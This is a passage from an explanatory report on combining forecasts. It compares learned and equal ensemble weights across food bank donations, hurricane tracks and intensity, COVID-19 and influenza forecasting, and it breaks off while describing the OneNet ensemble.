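In the east, FoodRL was significantly better than equal weights and fitted weights, but not significantly better than reinforcement learning without groups. In the west, it was significantly better than fitted weights and reinforcement learning without groups, but its lead of 0.42 percentage points over equal weights was not significant. The evidence that FoodRL improves on equal weights therefore comes from one food bank and about 24 months.

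The fitted weights were close to equal in the east, probably because an average over 252 random weights is already close to a plain average and the algorithm ran for only 50 generations.

The choice of learning algorithm also affects the result. With soft actor-critic instead of PPO, FoodRL's MAPE was 10.95 in the east and 13.82 in the west, which is worse than equal weights in the west. The researchers report these numbers beside the final test results for PPO. If the test results influenced the choice of algorithm, the PPO results make FoodRL look somewhat better than it would be on new data.

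An error near 10% isn't unusual for this kind of data either. Sharmile and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary time-series models had errors as low as 9% on total donations, though for different years.

### Surges and declines

Sharma and colleagues also sorted the months into five groups by how much donations had changed. The table gives the MAPE for the two most important methods.

| Type of month | East, equal weights | East, FoodRL | West, equal weights | West, FoodRL |
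|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme increase | 41.22 | 41.72 | 26.77 | 26.90 |
| Moderate increase | 7.59 | 7.73 | 12.25 | 13.14 |
| Slight trend | 10.30 | 8.82 | 8.41 | 7.75 |
| Moderate decline | 13.64 | 9.05 | 15.40 | 14.68 |
| Extreme decline | 12.57 | 7.65 | 15.82 | 14.07 |

All four combinations forecast the extreme increases poorly, with errors above 41% in the east and about 27% in the west. Equal weights were marginally the best in both regions. The eastern errors have a standard deviation of exactly zero for all four methods, which suggests that this category contains a single month. That month accounts for 1.7 of the 9.77 points in FoodRL's average error.

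Equal weights did better in all four comparisons for increases, and FoodRL did better in the other six. This could happen if FoodRL simply made lower forecasts than the equal-weight average, because a low forecast is closer to the outcome when donations fall. FoodRL's reward is based on MAPE, which also favours low forecasts.

Low forecasts probably explain only part of the gain. To reduce the eastern error in extreme declines from 12.57% to 7.65%, FoodRL's forecasts would have needed to be about 4% lower than those from equal weights. Lowering the forecast by the same percentage in the extreme month would have raised the error there to about 44%, but the actual error was 41.72%. FoodRL must therefore have lowered its forecasts more in some months than in others.

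A food bank can't use these results to choose a method for next month, because the researchers sorted the months after seeing the outcomes. A manager at the end of August doesn't know whether September will bring a surge or a decline.

### Do donations rise or fall in a disaster?

Sharma and colleagues write that in-kind donations often drop during disasters, when demand for food is highest. In their data for the east, however, donations surged in July and September 2018, and they link these surges to hurricanes Chris and Florence. The link to Florence is convincing, but Chris stayed offshore, so the July surge may have had another cause.

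Marthak (2020, *Characterizing And Planning For Key Logistic Obstacles In Food Banks Operations*) studied two food banks hit by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 and describes a rise in donations as typical after a natural disaster. Texas A&M (2025) reports that disaster-relief nonprofits usually receive a surge in donations, and that the first week's donations often overwhelm them while they are still working out what people need.

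The direction of the error matters for planning because a food bank that expects a shortfall buys food and looks for donors, while one that expects a surge books trucks, volunteers and storage. A forecast 41% too low would have led the eastern food bank to seek more food when it needed to prepare for a surge.

### What FoodRL responds to

FoodRL is often closer to a model of donation patterns than to the reweighting methods in the earlier sections. Its state doesn't include any forecaster's recent errors, although Sharma and colleagues describe its weights as responding to recent performance. The errors enter only through the reward, which has no effect after training. If one group of forecasts were badly wrong for six months of the test, FoodRL would have no direct record of it.

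The network can still change the weights it gives the forecasts when the pattern of donations changes. It might have learned to favour forecasts that rely mostly on recent data when the slope over the last four months is steep. This could work well in a long decline if the training data contained similar ones, and it may be why FoodRL did so well in the eastern declines. But a fixed policy has no basis for choosing weights after a change unlike anything in the training data.

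### The extra meals

Sharma and colleagues say that better monthly forecasts would provide about 1.66 million additional meals a year, at 1.2 pounds per meal. But in the east, FoodRL's mean absolute error was 564,660 pounds a month, compared with 635,410 for equal weights. The difference of about 71,000 pounds a month comes to about 0.7 million meals a year. In the west, the difference is only 2,950 pounds a month, or about 30,000 meals a year.

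The claimed number would fit a comparison with a weaker forecaster, such as ARIMA, whose eastern error was 177,000 pounds a month higher than FoodRL's. A food bank that can take a plain average of its forecasts for free shouldn't credit that whole difference to FoodRL.

A smaller forecast error doesn't bring in more food, so even 0.7 million is not an estimate of extra meals. If the food bank expects 5.5 million pounds and receives 5 million, it would have had the same 5 million to distribute with a perfect forecast. A better forecast adds meals only if it saves food that would otherwise have spoiled, for example because no truck or storage was available. To estimate the benefit, the researchers would need to know how much food the eastern food bank throws away and how much of that waste comes from poor forecasts. The pilot they are running there could provide this information.

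### Why past errors cannot foresee a first shock

Suppose two Septembers have identical histories up to 31 August. One has a hurricane and receives 8 million pounds of food donations, while the other has no hurricane and receives 4.7 million. Any rule that uses only past donations and past errors gives the same weights and the same forecast for both. The outcomes are 3.3 million pounds apart, so the forecast must be wrong by at least 1.65 million pounds in one of them. This limit applies to equal weights, fixed share, FoodRL and any other rule with the same information.

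These numbers are close to what probably happened in the east. If donations in the extreme month were 8 million pounds, a 41% error means the combined forecast was about 4.7 million. All four methods were 41% to 47% too low, so nearly the whole pool was probably too low, and reweighting could have done little to correct that.

Past errors become useful from the second observation onwards, but monthly data arrive very slowly. By the time the September total is available, the surge may be ending, and shifting weight towards the highest forecasts will then make October's forecast too high.

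### Using information about the event

The usual remedy is to add information that past donations don't contain. The index of lockdown rules given to a pretrained model in the French demand test had a similar purpose. Sharmile and colleagues point out that predictable disasters such as hurricanes leave time for forecasting, unlike disasters that strike without warning.

Whether a forecast can account for a disaster depends on its horizon. Hurricane Florence came ashore on 14 September 2018, so a forecast for September made on 31 August could not have included it, but a weekly forecast made on 9 September could have, because the storm was already heading for the Carolinas.

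The food bank itself used this information. WilmingtonBiz (2018) reports that the food bank stocked its partner organisations with food, water and supplies before Florence made landfall. Werbicki, the food bank's president, writes that it distributed nearly 6 million pounds in the three months after the storm.

The size of the effect is harder to predict. A storm like Florence may hit a particular food bank once in twenty years, so that food bank's own records can't give a reliable estimate. Combining records from many food banks would help. In *Food Bank Responses to Major Disasters*, Peng, Ando and Gundersen (2025) used quarterly data from 200 American food banks for 2016–2019 and found that food banks distributed more food when disasters were more severe, especially after floods. They found no effect on food banks in neighbouring areas. They measured food going out, but the same analysis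 of food coming in would give a forecaster a starting estimate. Their measures of severity are deaths, injuries and property damage, which are known only afterwards, so a forecaster would need a substitute such as predicted rainfall.

Marthak's study gives some support for using outside information. An econometric model, a type that can relate donations to other variables, had the smallest error of the models tested for the Houston food bank during the relief period.

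A forecaster can multiply the size of an effect by its probability. If a hurricane would add 3 million pounds and has a 40% chance of hitting the area, the expected addition is 1.2 million. This forecast has the smallest expected squared error, but it will be wrong whether or not the hurricane hits, since the true addition will be near zero or near 3 million. For planning, the size and probability are more useful separately than as an average.

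### Restarting the weights for each storm

Hurricane forecasting is an easier case because the forecasters in the ensemble are physical models of the atmosphere that already use current observations of each storm. The problem is deciding which models to trust for that storm.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *OMuLeT*, combined up to 28 models to predict where a storm will be up to 48 hours later. OMuLeT builds each weight from three parts:

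weight = long-run weight + adjustment for this storm + adjustment for the horizon

The long-run weight reflects how well a model forecast past storms. Both adjustments start at zero for every new storm and change every six hours as the storm's true position becomes known. When the storm ends, OMuLeT adds a fraction of the storm's adjustment to the long-run weight.

Suppose two models have long-run weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second does much better in one storm, which moves the weights to 0.3 and 0.7. If the fraction of that change carried over is 0.1, the next storm starts from 0.57 and 0.43. A method without the restart would start it from 0.3 and 0.7, even if the last storm was unusual.

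A 48-hour forecast can't be scored for two days, so the weights until then are based on incomplete information. When a new storm position arrives, OMuLeT goes back 48 hours and recomputes all the updates since then, which the paper calls a "restart". It also keeps the weights for neighbouring horizons similar, so that errors in the 6-hour forecasts can affect the 48-hour weights before any 48-hour forecast has been scored. This matters because the average storm in the data lasted only about six days.

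Not every model covers every storm, and on average only 19 were available. OMuLeT rescales the weights of the available models. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the second model is missing, the others get 0.71 and 0.29.

The researchers tuned the method on 84 storms from 2012–2014 and tested it on 128 storms from 2015–2018. The table gives the average distance in miles between the predicted and true positions.

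| Method | 12 hours ahead | 24 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 26.09 | 40.20 | 68.49 |
| Official forecast | 26.58 | 40.97 | 68.47 |
| ORION, an earlier adaptive method | 25.50 | 39.04 | 66.27 |
| OMuLeT | 24.94 | 37.08 | 59.08 |

OMuLeT's error was 14% lower than that of equal weights at 48 hours and 4% lower at 12 hours. ORION also recomputes its past updates but doesn't keep a separate set of long-run weights, so those weights may account for much of OMuLeT's advantage. The researchers did not test OMuLeT without the storm adjustment, so the value of starting the adjustment from zero is unknown.

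The comparison with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecast is less fair. Some models in the pool, including the American global model that generally had the highest weight, finish running only after the Center has published its forecast for the same hour, so OMuLeT could use newer information than the official forecasters had. The comparison with equal weights doesn't have this problem because both methods used the same models.

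A food bank could copy the structure by keeping one set of weights for ordinary months and using a temporary set during a disaster. This would keep disaster months from distorting the ordinary weights. It would help less with forecasts during the disaster, because a hurricane gives a food bank only one or two monthly totals to learn from, while OMuLeT has about 24 positions per storm. Weekly or daily donation records would make the temporary weights more useful.

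### Learning how to respond to errors

The robust-optimisation ensemble of Boussioux, Mao and Bertsimas (2023), in *Ensemble Modeling for Time Series Forecasting*, predicts a tropical cyclone's intensity, meaning its highest sustained wind speed, 24 hours ahead. Its weights follow a rule learned from past data:

β_t = β_0 + V_0 Z_t

Here β_t holds the weights at time t, β_0 the basic weights, and Z_t the forecasters' latest errors, while V_0 sets how much each error changes each weight. For example, if the rule takes 0.02 off a forecaster's weight for every knot its last forecast was too high, a forecast 10 knots too high would reduce its weight from 0.5 to 0.3. The weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one, and a constant forecast in the pool acts as an intercept.

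The method chooses β_0 and V_0 to perform well even if the forecasts in the training data were off by a limited amount in the most harmful direction. In practice this is a regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty is needed because even seven forecasters with three past errors each require 154 coefficients.

The researchers used forecasts for 2016–2019 and tested on the last 30% of them. The table gives errors in knots, where "worst 5%" is the average of the largest 5% of errors.

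| Forecast | Atlantic, MAE | Atlantic, worst 5% | Eastern Pacific, MAE | Eastern Pacific, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9.4 | 35.2 | 10.9 | 38.2 |
| Official forecast | 8.4 | 29.8 | 10.6 | 44.3 |
| Regression with fixed weights | 7.7 | 27.2 | 9.7 | 39.2 |
| Adaptive weights | 7.4 | 28.6 | 8.8 | 34.1 |

In the Atlantic, fixed regression weights reduced the error by 1.7 knots compared with equal weights, and adapting them reduced it by only another 0.3. Adaptation helped more in the eastern Pacific, where it also reduced the largest errors. Even there, the worst 5% of forecasts were wrong by 34 knots on average, enough for a category 3 hurricane to be forecast as a category 1.

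Boussioux and colleagues also showed how the method fails when a shock is new. They simulated ten forecasters of a wave-shaped series over 4,000 steps. They fitted and selected every method on the first 3,000 steps, then shifted each forecaster's bias by a random amount at step 3,400. On the last 1,000 steps, the adaptive ensemble had an RMSE of 0.2075, worse than equal weights (0.1770), fixed share (0.1125) and a regression refitted continually on recent data (0.0495).

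The learned rule failed because V_0 stayed fixed. Its weights responded to the new errors, but in the way that had suited the old ones. FoodRL's policy also stays fixed after training, so it has the same weakness, and it doesn't even receive the errors. The learned rule did better when the forecasters' errors changed gradually rather than suddenly, with an RMSE of 0.0753 compared with 0.0821 for the refitted regression.

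It also needed a lot of data. With a history of only 100 steps, its RMSE under gradual change was 0.2565, worse than the 0.2059 of equal weights and the 0.0854 of the refitted regression. The eastern food bank had about 100 months of training data. The result doesn't apply directly to FoodRL, which is a different method, but it is a reason to distrust complicated rules learned from a hundred observations.

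Continual refitting is therefore the safer choice after an unprecedented shock. It forecasts the steps after the shock better, but not the shock itself.

### Wider ranges and human judgement

A food bank can also plan for a surge without predicting its date. Suppose the forecast is 5 million pounds and the average error in ordinary months is 10%, or 0.5 million. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time runs from about 4 to 6 million. A surge to 8 million is far outside that range because it was calculated from months without hurricanes.

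Extending the range to 8 million all year would make it nearly useless, so it is better to extend it only when a storm threatens. Suppose reserving overflow storage costs $5,000 for the month and an unprepared food bank would lose $100,000 worth of food in a surge. Reserving is worthwhile if the chance of a surge is above 5%. One extreme month in 24 is about 4%, so the reservation is not worthwhile in an ordinary month, but it is when a hurricane is likely to hit.

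Staff can also overrule the forecast. After Florence, volunteers at East Carolina University collected and sorted food for the eastern food bank using its list of most-needed items (ECU, 2018). The staff knew about the drive, but it was not in the past donation data used to fit a model. Staff also know about planned changes. Sharmile and colleagues note that the food bank's Durham branch got a new warehouse in 2014, which allowed it to receive more food. The staff could have raised the Durham forecast before the warehouse opened, while a weighting rule could have adjusted only after forecast errors appeared.

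Judgement adds less when the models already include the relevant information. Hurricane Center forecasters study the model output and apply their own experience, yet their 48-hour track errors were almost identical to those of an equally weighted average of the models. Their Atlantic intensity forecasts were one knot more accurate than that average.

The food bank should therefore record what information the models lack, how much that information changes the forecast and when the override expires. For Florence, the override might have added 3 million pounds to the September forecast, 1 million to October's and nothing after that. The food bank should also keep the original forecast to check later whether the override helped. Boussioux and colleagues similarly recommend that users of their method monitor recent errors and keep a simpler combination or an official forecast ready as a replacement.

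## Deciding between learned and equal weights

The plain average of all the forecasters is the simplest fallback, and it is often hard to beat. FoodRL's lead over it, for example, was significant at only one of the two food banks. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, forecast economic growth from quarterly data for 1959–1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and, on average, worse than a model that used only past growth, but combinations often beat that model. The most successful combinations, such as the plain average, responded least to the forecasters' recent performance.

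Equal weights often forecast better than estimated ones. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, a name that Wang and colleagues trace to Stock and Watson. It is puzzling because the Bates–Granger formula gives the best weights from a set that includes equal weights, so the best weights can't be worse. Stock and Watson had difficulty explaining their result with the theory for stable processes.

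### The cost of estimating a weight

Suppose the utility has two forecasters whose errors are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 12 GWh. The best weights are 0.59 and 0.41, which give the combined error a variance of 59. Equal weights give a variance of (100 + 144)/4 = 61, so knowing the forecasters' skill perfectly would reduce the variance by only 2.

The utility has to estimate the weight from past errors, which makes the weight itself random. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, the variance of the combined error rises by

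var(w) × var(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)

The second factor here is 100 + 144 = 244. If the utility estimates the weight by regression on n past pairs of errors, var(w) is about 59/(244n), so the increase is about 59/n. Estimated weights do as well as equal weights when 59 + 59/n = 61, at about 30 weeks of errors. In practice the weight and the new forecasts are often correlated, because both come from the same data. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination can then be biased even if neither forecaster is.

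The break-even time depends heavily on how much the forecasters differ. In the table, the first forecaster's errors always have a standard deviation of 10 GWh.

| Standard deviation of second forecaster's errors | Variance, best weights | Variance, equal weights | Weeks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 420 |
| 11 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 110 |
| 12 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 30 |
| 15 | 69.2 | 81.3 | 6 |

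All of these weeks have to come from the same state of the process. If drift leaves only the last ten weeks usable, the variance with estimated weights is about 59 + 5.9 = 64.9, which is worse than the 61 from equal weights. Outdated weights can also raise the variance by more than they used to lower it. If the two forecasters swap places, so that the first now has the larger errors, the old weights give a variance of 67, which is 6 worse than equal weights. Before the swap, they were only 2 better.

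Weights are harder to estimate for a larger pool. Suppose there are ten forecasters with uncorrelated errors, five with a standard deviation of 10 GWh and five with 12. The best weights give the combined forecast an error variance of 11.8, and equal weights give 12.2. A regression has to estimate nine weights, so it needs about 270 weeks of data to match equal weights. Weighting by inverse squared error ignores the correlations and needs only about 53 weeks. For this reason, Smith and Wallis (2009), quoted by Claeskens and colleagues, recommended ignoring the correlations when estimating weights.

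Equal weights can do much worse than the best weights after a large change. In the second week after the factory closure, combining the average of 25 old weeks with the last-week rule gives an RMSE of 18.7 GWh with equal weights and 13.8 GWh with the best weights. With a gap that large, even weights estimated from a few weeks of errors would be better than equal ones.

### Why a gain is hard to prove

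*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a second explanation. When two combinations use the same forecasters, the usual accuracy tests often can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because variation from the forecasters themselves hides the effect of the weights.

In the two-forecaster example, the squared errors of the two combinations differ by 2 on average, but the weekly difference has a standard deviation of about 22 if the errors are normally distributed. The average difference would reach two standard errors only after about 480 weeks, or more than nine years. Comparing the two forecasters directly takes less time, but still about 130 weeks. A utility could therefore break even within a year and still lack statistical evidence of a gain for most of a decade.

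Equal weights are optimal when all forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has equally correlated errors. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a similar result for forecasts of whole probability distributions, and calls equal performance a plausible default when differences in skill are uncertain.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub compared learned and equal weights in real time while the epidemic kept changing. From April 2020 it collected weekly forecasts from academic, government and industry teams and combined them for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023) describe two years of this work, with forecasts of reported cases and deaths in each state one to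 four weeks ahead.

Each team submitted quantiles instead of a single number, seven for cases and 23 for deaths. The Hub scored them with the weighted interval score (WIS), which for K quantiles is

WIS = (1/K) Σ 2 (1[y ≤ q_k] − τ_k)(q_k − y)

Here q_k is the forecast for quantile level τ_k, y is the outcome, and 1[y ≤ q_k] is 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives 80, 100 and 130 for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles and the outcome is 120. The three terms are 20, 20 and 5, and the WIS is their mean, 15. Lower scores are better. With only the 50% quantile, the WIS is the absolute error.

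The learned weights, which the researchers call trained, came from five steps each week:

1. Compute each forecaster's score over the last 12 weeks relative to a baseline that repeats the latest count. A relative score r below 1 is better than the baseline.
2. Keep the ten forecasters with the lowest relative scores.
3. Give each of them a weight proportional to e^{−θr}. With θ = 5, relative scores of 0.8 and 1.0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27 to a pair of forecasters.
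4. Choose the θ that would have given the combination the lowest WIS over the same 12 weeks. If θ is 0, the ten weights are equal.
5. Take the weighted mean or the weighted median of the forecasts at each quantile.

The researchers developed the method between July 2020 and April 2021. They tried training windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks and the full history, and found only slight evidence that 8 to 12 weeks worked best. During development, the trained combinations beat equal weights for both cases and deaths. The researchers then fixed the settings and tested them on new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022.

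For deaths, the trained combinations were again better, and the weighted median beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week. For cases, the trained combinations were much worse, even though they had done better over the nine months of development data. Mean WIS was about 2,005 higher for the weighted mean and 2,387 higher for the weighted median than for the equally weighted median.

### From best to worst within weeks

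The best forecaster of cases often became one of the worst a few weeks later. In July 2021, at the start of the Delta wave, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub to predict rapid growth, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and within weeks it had the worst score. The same thing happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

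Learned weights can do worse than equal weights when a trend changes. Suppose weekly cases double for three weeks, from 100 to 800, stay at 800 for a week and then fall to 400. A forecaster that always predicts doubling is right the first three times, while one that repeats the last count is 100, 200 and 400 too low. Any rule that weights forecasters by these errors will favour the first, which then predicts 1,600 for a week with 800 cases. Equal weights would give 1,200. The following week, the first forecaster predicts 1,600 again, and there are only 400 cases.

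Forecasting deaths was easier because reported cases rise and fall before deaths do. The best models used case counts as an input, so they could often predict a turning point, and a few stayed accurate throughout.

Ray and colleagues also computed, with hindsight, the best weights for each week. For cases, at least one forecaster had a weight of 0.25 or more on about 95% of the dates, so the best weights were far from equal. But they were only weakly correlated from one week to the next. Unequal weights could have helped the Hub much more than in the two-forecaster example, where the best weights are nearly equal, but it wasn't possible to tell from past scores which forecaster to favor.

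### Why the Hub used a median

The Hub switched from a mean to a median in July 2020 because some forecasts were wildly wrong. Ray, Brooks and colleagues give an example from Ohio in an April 2021 report on the project. In February 2021 the state reported a large batch of older deaths, and about a third of that week's forecasts then predicted far more deaths than had ever been reported there. The median was hardly affected, but a trained mean that gave these forecasts even a little weight was absurdly high. If one forecast is 10,000 with a weight of 0.01 and all the others are 100, the weighted mean is 199 and the median is 100.

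The median also has a drawback. At the start of each wave of cases, at most two forecasters predicted the growth accurately, and so few forecasts have little effect on a median of dozens. The median forecasts of cases tended to be too low.

In November 2021, after the trained median had done well on deaths for a long time, the Hub adopted it as the official forecast of deaths but kept the equally weighted median for cases. In January 2022 the researchers tested a limit on any one forecaster's weight. Such a limit matters because a forecaster with more than half of the weight effectively determines the weighted median. For cases, a limit of 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the score, mostly in short periods near the peaks. For deaths, a limit of 0.3 or higher made little difference, because the method rarely gave one forecaster a large weight. A limit of 0.1, which makes the ten weights equal,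 did not help with either. The Hub adopted 0.3. The test used past data, so it is weaker evidence than the prospective one, but the limit seemed to do little harm to the forecasts of deaths.

The trained method didn't carry over to Europe, where it was worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths in 32 countries. About half of the European forecasters covered only a few countries, so many of the ten best overall had no forecast for a given country. The method had to spread their weights over the few that did.

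### Scoring with data as first reported

The Ohio deaths were later reassigned to the weeks in which they occurred, so the February figure that forecasters first saw differed greatly from the final one. Revisions like this can change which forecaster looks best. Suppose the utility first reports demand of 100 GWh and corrects it to 110 a month later, after checking its meters. A forecast of 101 looks better than one of 109 until the correction and worse afterwards. A test that computes the weights from the corrected figure would favour the second forecaster a month before the correction was available.

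Ray and colleagues computed the weights for each date using only the data available on that date. They then judged the combined forecasts against the figures as they stood in May 2022, which left five weeks for the last figures to be revised. The ranking of the methods didn't change when they excluded the 531 forecasts, out of 19,256, that reporting anomalies had affected.

A comparison between forecasts is hard to interpret when they used different versions of the data. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that its model, Influpaint, was competitive with the CDC's combined influenza forecast over two seasons. But Influpaint received the final, revised figures for past weeks, while the CDC's forecasters had only the early ones.

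### Influenza weights pulled towards equality

McAndrew and Reich (2019), in *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data*, tested a way to learn weights without relying too much on early data. They combined 21 forecasters that predicted the percentage of outpatient visits for flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead in ten US regions and the whole country. The weights start equal each season and change weekly.

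The method estimates what share of the outcomes each forecaster explains best, and then mixes in an equal share for everyone, called a prior. With a prior of strength ρ, the weight is

w_i = (data share_i + ρ/21) / (1 + ρ)

The prior is a fixed percentage of the number of observations, so its influence doesn't fade as the season goes on. The next table shows the weights for a forecaster with half of the data share and for one with none.

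| Prior | Weight if the data share is 0.5 | Weight if the data share is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.496 | 0.0005 |
| 8% | 0.466 | 0.004 |
| 20% | 0.425 | 0.008 |

Even a pull that looks small builds up, because the method computes the data shares from the weights and repeats the calculation until both settle. In 2017/18, the weights swung from nearly all on one forecaster to nearly all on another with the 1% prior, but moved much less with the 8% and 20% priors.

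McAndrew and Reich set the pull toward equal weights at 8% because that gave the best result in the 2010/11 season, then tested it on the next seven seasons. They scored each combination by the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. The 8% version beat equal weights in every season, by 0.06 to 0.21, although the gain in the weakest season, 2012/13, was not clearly significant. The average gain of 0.13 means it gave the actual outcome about 13% more probability. The gain shrank from 0.16 one week ahead to 0.09 four weeks ahead. The 20% version also beat equal weights every season, but the 1% version did not, so too much pull was safer than too little.

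They also tested fixed weights learned from all earlier seasons. These did better than the weekly weights for about the first ten weeks of each season. Over whole seasons the two performed nearly equally, with no significant difference in any season. They suggest starting from the weights learned in earlier seasons, when available, instead of equal weights.

Weights learned from earlier seasons have done well in real time. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes a weighted combination of 21 models that came second in the CDC's 2017/18 forecasting challenge and beat the CDC's unweighted average. That average included all the models in the challenge, however, so some of the difference may have come from the choice of models rather than the weights.

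### Newer influenza results

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applies the Hub's method, with the weight limit of 0.3, to forecasts of influenza hospital admissions over three seasons. It compares weighted means and weighted medians, each with windows of 2, 4 and 6 weeks, to the equally weighted median that the CDC publishes. The table shows four of these six versions. Each number is the version's WIS divided by that of the published forecast, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

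| Season and level | Median, 2 weeks | Median, 4 weeks | Mean, 2 weeks | Mean, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, national | 1.10 | 0.97 | 2.32 | 3.53 |
| 2023–24, national | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| 2024–25, national | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 2022–23, states | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 2023–24, states | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2024–25, states | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

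Trained weights were better in 23 of the 36 comparisons, counting the versions with a 6-week window. At least one version won in every row, but none won in all six. The two-week mean won in five rows, but in the sixth its error was more than twice that of the published forecast. The six-week median won at both levels in the first two seasons and lost at both in the third, when admissions had several peaks, so anyone who chose it after two seasons would have had worse forecasts in the third.

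The trained versions did have one consistent advantage. In every season, their 95% ranges for the states contained the outcome at a rate closer to 95%. In 2022–23, the two-week median's ranges contained the outcome 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the published forecast.

Frutos and colleagues still prefer the equally weighted median until one trained version consistently does better. They couldn't carry weights over from one season to the next because the set of models kept changing, so each season began with at least six weeks without trained weights. They suggest testing weights that start equal and change gradually. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) did something similar with the 2023–24 forecasts. Its weights were equal in the first week and stayed nearly equal early in the season. Later, several forecasters lost weight and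 a few gained it, but the weights of those few were also more uncertain.

Equal weights make sense only among forecasters that are good enough to include. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared the CDC's combined influenza forecast for 2025–26 with prediction markets. The markets ranked at the 17th percentile of the individual models. The best mixture of the two, chosen with hindsight, gave the markets no weight, so an equal split would have made the forecast worse.

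### How far to shrink

Pulling estimated weights towards equal ones is called shrinkage. With N forecasters, the shrunk weight is

w_i = (1 − s)/N + s × (estimated weight_i)

where s is between 0 and 1. In the two-forecaster example, the best s after n weeks is about n/(n + 30), where 30 is the break-even time. The table gives the variance of the combined error.

| Weeks of past errors | Best s | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Shrunk weights |
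|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 61.0 | 64.9 | 60.5 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 59.5 |

At the break-even point, shrinking halfway toward equal weights is better than either extreme. If drift limits the useful history to 20 weeks, s should never go above 20/(20 + 30) = 0.4. The utility doesn't know its break-even time, because that depends on the difference in skill it is trying to estimate. Assuming a long one would be safer, since McAndrew and Reich lost less by shrinking too much than by shrinking too little.

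As another safeguard, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) suggest in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* adding the plain average to the pool as one more forecaster. The regret bounds for exponential weights then apply to the average too, so over a long period the method can't do much worse than equal weights. They also argue that the puzzle can arise when a method meant to match the best forecaster is used to try to beat all of them, or the reverse.

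### A procedure

A utility could put these results together as follows:

1. Remove forecasters that are broken or clearly useless, and give the rest equal weights. If any of them might produce absurd numbers, use the median instead of the mean.
2. Save every forecast, and save each outcome as first reported as well as its later corrections.
3. Compute learned weights in the background each week, using only the data available at the time. Compare them with the plain average and with a forecast that repeats the last value. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) includes both of these benchmarks, because the plain average separates the effect of the weights from the benefit of combining.
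4. Check whether the same forecasters lead in several separate periods, including at least one in which demand changed direction. A forecaster that leads only while demand is rising is likely to fail at the peak.
5. If the lead is stable, move part of the way towards the learned weights and limit the largest one. The Hub's 0.3 is reasonable for a pool of ten, but a pool of three needs a limit above one third.
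6. Move faster after a large change that has an obvious cause, such as the factory closure, because the differences in skill are then large enough to show within a few weeks.
7. Go back to equal weights if the leaders change, or if the combination does worse than the plain average for longer than chance would explain.

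## Testing an adaptive ensemble on past data

The utility can test whether learned weights would have helped by replaying its own records, with each weighting rule forecasting each week in turn as if the future were unknown. The replay is informative only if every rule receives each outcome on the date the utility actually received it. Researchers have broken this condition in several well-known tests of adaptive forecasters, which made their results look far better than they should have.

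### How long the weights wait for outcomes

Suppose that each week the utility forecasts demand four weeks ahead, and the factory closes. Nearly all the weight is on the average of old weeks, which is now 30 GWh too high. The rule that repeats the latest demand would do better, and it makes its first two good forecasts at the ends of weeks 1 and 2. If two good scores are enough to switch the weights, the switch comes after 6 weeks, because those forecasts are for weeks 5 and 6. The first forecast with the new weights is for week 10. If the utility could score each forecast as soon as it made it, the switch would come after 2 weeks.

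The combined forecast is therefore about 30 GWh too high for nine weeks. With a horizon of h weeks, it would be too high for 2h + 1 weeks, or three weeks if the horizon were one week. In the A and B example, each extra week of horizon added one bad week instead of two, because B was already the better forecaster in the first week after the break.

If the factory reopened after nine weeks, the ensemble would have just switched to the new weights, and its next four forecasts would be 30 GWh too low. The utility can update the weights sooner by also issuing one-week forecasts and using their scores as early evidence, much as OMuLeT linked neighbouring forecast horizons for hurricanes. This works only if the forecasters that do best one week ahead also do best four weeks ahead.

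### OneNet

*OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023), a well-known ensemble for drifting series, shows how much depends on this delay. It combines two neural networks that forecast many related series at once. The cross-time network forecasts each series from its own past, while the cross-variable network uses all the series together. The more accurate network kept changing as the data drifted. In the full version, both build on FSNet, an earlier network designed for continuous updating.

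OneNet sets the weights in three steps:

1. It computes exponential weights from each network's squared errors, with a separate pair of weights for every series. These are the long-term weights w_1 and w_2.
2. A small additional network takes the latest weighted forecasts and their outcome, and produces a short-term correction for each forecaster, b_1 and b_2.
3. The final weight of forecaster i is (w_i + b_i) divided by the sum of both corrected weights.

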